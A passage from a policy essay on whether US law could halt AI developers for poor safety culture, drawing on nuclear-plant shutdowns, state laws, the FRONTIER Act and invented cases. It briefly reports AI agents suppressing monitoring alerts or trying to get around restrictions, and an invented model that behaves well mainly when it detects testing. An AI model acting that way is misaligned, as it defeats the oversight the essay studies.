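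SB 53 might not help the three OpenAI researchers, though. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. If OpenAI fired Korbak over what he told METR, he would probably need to rely on some other law or show that he had raised the same concerns inside the company. If he won, a court could issue an order protecting him, but SB 53 wouldn't let it suspend OpenAI's training until the workplace improved, the way the NRC kept Millstone shut.

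The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

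The act sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to monitor AI developers regularly, which could matter more than the fines. The NRC learned about the problems at Peach Bottom and Millstone through years of inspections and complaints, and a state attorney general has no similar source of information. But the office will depend mainly on what companies report and won't have inspectors on site.

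### The White House accord

The federal government has asked AI companies to change how they organize safety work but hasn't required them to. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

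This resembles the NRC's orders to Millstone, which also brought in outsiders to check the company's work. But Northeast couldn't restart a reactor without a monitor that the NRC had approved, whereas an AI company that misses the December deadline can keep training its models. The company will have broken a public promise to the President, which may be embarrassing, or even costly if the government is a customer. Companies are also due to choose auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the first audits may have to begin without an agreed measure.

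### What California wants from OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had announced an investigation in September. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Boone reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misleading the public about its safety.

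Much of the suit concerns organizational failures. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments and misrepresenting its safety practices, which is close to what Stello said about Philadelphia Electric's managers. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that since July it had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but a weak defense, since similar problems at other companies don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

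The suit rests on two older parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state wants the following:

- court orders that OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance
- a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law
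- the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly
- any profits it made from the alleged violations

If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. The court could also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached, and impose a far larger penalty.

The orders matter more than the penalties, because a judge has wide discretion over their terms. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test, or to bring in an outside monitor and report to the court. In principle, the judge could also forbid a certain kind of training until OpenAI had adequate safeguards, which would in effect be a halt. The remedies in the news reports don't include a general ban on developing models, and a judge would probably prefer a narrower order that addressed the proven harm.

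Bonta also has a harder task than the NRC had, because he has to prove that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance, whereas the NRC only had to find that it lacked reasonable assurance. Nuisance cases can also take many years. California counties and cities sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would bind OpenAI during the case, but he would have to persuade a judge that he was likely to win and that the harm from waiting outweighed the harm to the company. OpenAI would answer that it has already fixed the gaps that made the July attack possible.

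## Whether an AI developer could be halted as Peach Bottom and Millstone were

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-US nationals from using two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the government let Anthropic restore them only after weeks of negotiation.

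So American officials can take an AI product offline at short notice. But Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around one model's safeguards, which is a problem with a product, whereas the NRC's complaint at Peach Bottom was about managers.

To halt an AI developer over how it is run, a government would need what the NRC had: authority to suspend operations, written duties that a company can breach, insiders who can report safely, a clear idea of what "stopped" means, a test for restarting, and a substitute for the lost service.

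### Authority to suspend

The Commerce Department based its June order on export-control law. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of those powers in this way. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubted that the law fits, partly because the department had said earlier that potential access to a controlled item doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

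After that, the government relied on requests. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 it had permission for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Next Web reported that an official denied that the White House approves releases and called companies' cooperation voluntary. Cooperation may be formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products.

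Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a clearer power. Members of both parties introduced them on July 23, 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill beyond referral to committees. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

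The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

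If the company demands a hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order, a phrase the NRC also uses for its immediately effective orders. The Secretary's evidence would have to show that a particular model is about to be dangerous, whereas Stello wrote that he lacked reasonable assurance about Philadelphia Electric. Bad management could support a finding that a model is about to be dangerous, but it would rarely be enough by itself.

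### Duties and the people who report breaches

Peach Bottom's operators broke existing rules that required them to be alert, whereas AI developers mostly write their own rules. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a company that commits to little in its framework has few commitments it could breach. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or circumvented its own commitments in the past two years.

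Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary White House accord extends to board oversight. But Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The FRONTIER Act would do somewhat better, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess their governance at least every six months. Like Little Harbor at Millstone, the verifier would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have to respond to each report, but the text of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), apparently contains no penalty for a bad assessment itself, so a company could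 disclose that it was badly run without being fined for it.

The bill is weaker on protecting insiders. An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such section. Verifiers would have a right of access to the company's staff, so a researcher could tell them about a hazard, but protection against dismissal would have to come from elsewhere. SB 53 protects some employees if they report to the people it specifies. The contractors who exposed Peach Bottom might not have qualified, since the statute covers employees.

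### What "stopped" would mean

Stello gave Philadelphia Electric 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to cold shutdown, which an inspector can confirm with a thermometer. Stopping the reactor ended the danger from running it, the company's income from it and its supply of power to the public, all at the same time. At an AI developer, a halt can end the danger, the income or the public's service without ending the other two.

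| Activity | What a halt could prevent | Main cost | Who could order it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Accidents during training; a more capable model under the same managers | Lost research time | A judge, if the company broke the law or created a nuisance |
| Internal use | Harm from models that staff use or test, such as the Hugging Face attack | Slower research; loss of any safety work that models do | A judge, on the same grounds |
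| Public service | Misuse by customers and failures in their hands | Customers lose the service or must switch | The Commerce Department, on disputed grounds; the European Commission, within the EU; a judge |

Halting public service would put the most pressure on managers, because customers pay for the service. But most of the known trouble in 2026 came from models in training or testing, and that work could continue while the public product was off. Halting training would address that danger more directly and hardly affect the public at first. However, the company could keep selling its existing models during the halt, whereas Northeast had no such income from Millstone while it was shut down.

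Internal use is the most awkward to stop. Developers use models to write software and monitor other models, so a complete ban could switch off some of the company's own safeguards. Japan's regulator dealt with a similar problem at Monju by letting the operator continue the work needed to keep the plant safe. An order halting an AI developer would need the same exception, and someone would have to check that the company didn't use it to continue ordinary research.

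A halted developer can also move its chips and staff to another model within hours. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because its emergency orders would cover modified versions of the named model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The developer could still proceed with an unrelated model unless the Secretary named it too. That makes sense if the danger lies in one model, but not if a manager ignores warnings, because the same manager will run the next project. An order about an organization should name an activity, such as all unattended agent runs, but the bill requires the Secretary to name models.

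A halted AI model is easier to replace than a closed reactor's power. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and customers could go to its competitors. Switching still takes work for a business that has built its software around one model, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the kill-switch bill raised concerns about business continuity. Most customers should be able to manage a few weeks without one company's models, unless officials halt several developers at once.

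### The test for starting again

Once the NRC had shut Peach Bottom, the plant stayed shut until the company restored the agency's confidence. The FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden on the government. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding that the risk was still imminent. To keep a developer halted for as long as Peach Bottom waited for its restart vote, the Secretary would need a final order and seven renewals.

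Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, an improvement on 1987, when Philadelphia Electric had to guess what they were. But the Secretary would have to lift the order as soon as the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could meet that test by repairing one piece of software.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a test closer to the NRC's. A developer would have to make the case that its work is safe, which could include evidence of its safety culture or a high enough score from independent assessors. These assessments would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of sending expert teams to nuclear plants. The research on American plants does not establish what score counts as healthy, so a score would be weak grounds for letting a developer resume work. Evidence of how its people handled particular warnings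 would be better.

### An invented case of ignored alarms

Suppose a large California developer runs thousands of agents on its research computers overnight. A monitoring program raises an alert whenever an agent tries to get around a restriction. Nobody has been hurt, but for five months the two people on the night shift who are supposed to read the alerts have closed most of them unread. Their manager sees the weekly figures and has told them to keep the queue empty.

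No government inspector works at the company, so the state learns about the alerts only if someone reports them. SB 53 probably protects an engineer on the team who does this if her job includes managing the risk of serious incidents and she reasonably believes that the alerts point to a serious danger.

Next, the attorney general must show that the company breached its published framework. If the framework promises that staff will review every alert, the case is easy and the company faces a fine. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring," the company will argue that it had a monitor. The state could also sue under the consumer protection and nuisance laws it is using against OpenAI. In that suit, Boone reports, California's attorney general points out that OpenAI had found its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. That finding matters here because the invented company's lawyers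 could blame the model for some of the missed alerts.

The state would struggle to obtain the halt itself. A judge could order the company to stop its overnight runs, but only after the state had shown that it was likely to win, and the company would meanwhile promise to hire more staff. Stello, by contrast, needed only a week to order Peach Bottom shut down. Export controls would be a poor fit because the conduct is domestic and internal to the company.

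The FRONTIER Act would make a halt possible but not easy. Unread alerts show that nobody would notice an attack, but not that one is coming. The Secretary might well have enough evidence to order a halt if some of the alerts recorded agents trying to break into a hospital network, but probably not if they recorded agents reading files they didn't need, even though the managers would have behaved equally badly in both cases.

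Suppose the company agrees to a court order to avoid a trial. It stops all unattended agent runs and may resume them when an outside monitor is satisfied. The company replaces the manager. Staff must now answer each alert within 15 minutes, or the run stops automatically.

The monitor can then plant false alerts at random times and count how many the staff catch. The NRC couldn't do this at Peach Bottom, where crews knew when an examiner was watching. If the monitor plants 60 alerts and the staff catch them all, it can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of alerts like those. Some of the planted alerts should be serious enough that a manager has to stop an expensive run, since the manager was the larger problem. The monitor should also check that real alerts reach a person, in case an agent has learned to block them.

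The company could resume with a few dozen agents during the day, then return to full overnight runs after some weeks of good results. The planted alerts would continue for a year. This looks like a workable test, and a better one than a survey of attitudes. But no agency has the staff or authority to run it, so it depends on the company's consent or a judge willing to supervise it for that long.

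### An invented case of dismissed researchers

In the second case, three researchers at another developer find that a model behaves well mainly when it detects that it is being tested. They tell a vice president, who says the launch date won't move. They then tell the attorney general. The company fires two of them for copying internal files, and over the next two months their colleagues almost stop filing hazard reports.

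Current law works reasonably well for the two researchers. They reported to an authority named in SB 53, so if they showed that the report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to the company. They might win, but by then the company would probably have released the model, and the court wouldn't decide whether their colleagues felt free to speak.

A state could try suing a developer over its employees' silence about safety problems. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit seeks penalties, damages and an injunction (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). But Florida relies on claims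 such as deception, negligence and nuisance, which concern harm to the public. Employees' fear of speaking up would be evidence in such a case, but a judge would have little reason to make the company's treatment of them a condition of its next launch.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't help much either. A verifier could report that the company's hazard reporting had collapsed, but the Secretary could suspend work only if the model itself met the test for imminent catastrophe.

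Millstone suggests another way, since the NRC only had to withhold permission to restart reactors that were already idle. AI developers also pause on their own, before a release and between training runs. If they needed a regulator's approval to proceed at those points, the regulator could ask about the dismissals without claiming an emergency.

The closest thing to this in the United States is the informal approval process that held back GPT-5.6. In principle, an official could tell the company that its model won't be approved until it deals with the dismissals. But no published rule would support the demand, and the company would have no formal order to challenge. The official could also drop the demand for any reason, and the dismissed researchers would never know why.

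If the company had to satisfy an outside monitor before the launch, the first condition should be a written answer to the researchers' finding from someone other than the vice president. The hazard is more urgent than the personnel dispute, and managers at Millstone had often left the concern itself unaddressed. The company would also need a board to review proposed dismissals, as Northeast did.

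The monitor would then have to find out whether people were willing to speak up about safety. This would be harder than at Millstone, where nearly 2,600 employees answered one survey. A safety team might have 40 members, so one or two answers could move the average, and a manager might guess who wrote what. Researchers can also find other jobs quickly, so the most frightened may leave, and the survey results would then look better. The monitor should interview people who have left, and the company would have to release them from any agreement not to talk.

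If the company responds to the finding, and hazard reports start to arrive again and get answers, the monitor could recommend the launch and stay on for a year. Even if the dismissals turn out to have been justified, the company should have to show that reporting has recovered.

### The case for judging the organization

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI companies as organizations. They argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. For example, it could apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.

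They argue that rules based on models go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. A company's spending changes more slowly and is easier for legislators to follow.

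They also point to dangers that come from how a developer operates rather than from its models. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to screen employees who then sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such failures. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight.

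Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about which companies a law should cover. They describe possible duties for those companies, ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and endorse none of them. They do not propose that a covered company should have to stop when its managers fail, but some of their reasons support that requirement.

One advantage of evidence about people is that it can be available by the time a model is being trained. They note that this is when a model's dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge and are hardest to measure. Peach Bottom's operators slept on shift for months without causing an accident, and the invented company's alerts went unread before anyone was hurt. Evidence about people is also easier for an outsider to judge. An ordinary investigator can establish whether a manager read a warning and what he did next, while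 experts may disagree for years about what a model's internal workings mean.

This argument is limited because a company's carefulness doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous. Organizational evidence can justify doubting what a company says about its models, but it can't replace testing them.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers want audits of developers' safety culture to be common practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) urges auditors to look beyond written policies and check whether a company actively searches for hidden weaknesses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found writers on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI could build on proven frameworks.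 But an audit is a much milder measure than a halt, and Millstone's history gives less reason for optimism, because Northeast's own reviewers identified the problems in its culture several times before anyone made the company act.

INPO also has admirers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, uses the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can use companies' own expertise to improve safety. Ball suggested a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-approved private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. A certifier could presumably withdraw a badly run company's certificate, but this would expose the company to lawsuits without stopping its work.

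### Vague standards and staged compliance

A company that can lose its business over "culture" will reasonably ask what it has to do. The government's current methods make that question harder to answer. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would see how the White House vets models before release.

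*From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes a respectable case for broad standards. It argues that regulators know less than developers about how to make AI safe, so they should set principles and let the developers work out the practices. The few companies at the frontier can cope with some uncertainty. The paper also notes that American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and later became more principle-based.

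But a principle that is clear enough for an audit may be too vague to justify a halt. It would be best to halt a developer only for conduct that anyone would recognize as a failure, such as managers knowingly leaving alarms unread or punishing people for reporting hazards. Companies would then know in advance what to avoid, and officials wouldn't have to define a good culture.

Another problem is that companies can comply with specific standards just for show. Northeast had a strong incentive to behave well while Little Harbor was monitoring it. *Catastrophic Liability* warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures," and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a company cannot simply install the elements of a safety culture and predict their effects on risk.

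A regulator can't stop managers from faking a good safety culture, but it can make faking harder. Planted alerts work because staff don't know which ones are false, and old records are hard to improve afterward, as JAEA found at Monju. Monitoring should also continue well after the company resumes work. Even if managers keep up the pretense for two years, the public gets most of what it wanted if hazards are reported and fixed throughout that time.

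### Political misuse

The events of June make this objection a practical concern. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models that month, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of the Trump administration, concedes that the Commerce order may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could use the same informal power to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give one party early access to a new model before an election.

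Organizational grounds for halting an AI developer would be easier to abuse than technical ones. Any large company has an unhappy employee and a manager who missed a warning, so an official looking for a pretext could find it there.

The best reply is that the power already exists in a worse form, and Congress could add limits. The center suggests disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act includes some of these limits. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the act.

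These limits have gaps. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days before a judge considered any other objection. An official could also try to avoid the act by citing another ground, such as trade policy. And the power would belong to one cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A commission with members from both parties would be slower but harder to use against an enemy. At the NRC, staff officials signed the orders that halted Peach Bottom and set Millstone's conditions, but commissioners voted on the restarts.

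### Lost ground to rivals

Philadelphia Electric's customers couldn't switch to another utility while Peach Bottom was shut, but a halted AI developer's customers could switch to a rival within a day, and its rivals would keep training models. Chinese developers would also gain, and an American order couldn't stop them. Among the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan say they can't answer are how large America's lead over authoritarian adversaries is and how regulation might affect it.

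Among American companies, this is partly an argument for halts. Losing customers to a better-run competitor punishes a developer more than a $1 million fine could, and other developers will notice. But they may also see that they have a reason to hide their problems. The manager at Millstone who feared a low SALP score put off dealing with a faulty cooling system, and an AI manager would have much more at stake.

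The reply is weaker when the rivals are foreign. Halts can be narrow and short, and most organizational failures wouldn't require stopping a whole company. OpenAI paused its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn and remained one of the leading developers. A two-year halt, like those at Peach Bottom and Millstone, would probably drop a developer from the frontier. Officials would know this, so they might never order one.

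### No agreed baseline

INPO's inspectors could tell Philadelphia Electric that its standards were "unacceptably low" because they had seen dozens of other plants. Nobody has comparable experience of AI developers. Only a few developers are at the frontier, their methods change every year, and the leading ones have revised their safety commitments.

An industry body could build up that experience. Officials are considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, according to Lawfare, which published a proposal for one. Under the proposal, all frontier developers would have to obey the organization's rules, but they could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, and the proposal relies on the supervisor and the organization's governance design to prevent both.

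Compulsory membership in an AI inspection body seems wise, because the companies that would most need its inspections are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary one. INPO is voluntary, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are now balking at joining it.

Until such a body exists, the lack of a baseline will hinder ending a halt more than starting one. An official can recognize unread alarms as a failure without having visited dozens of developers. But deciding how many alarms a good company misses, or how many of its researchers would still hesitate to report a hazard, requires comparing developers in a way nobody yet can.
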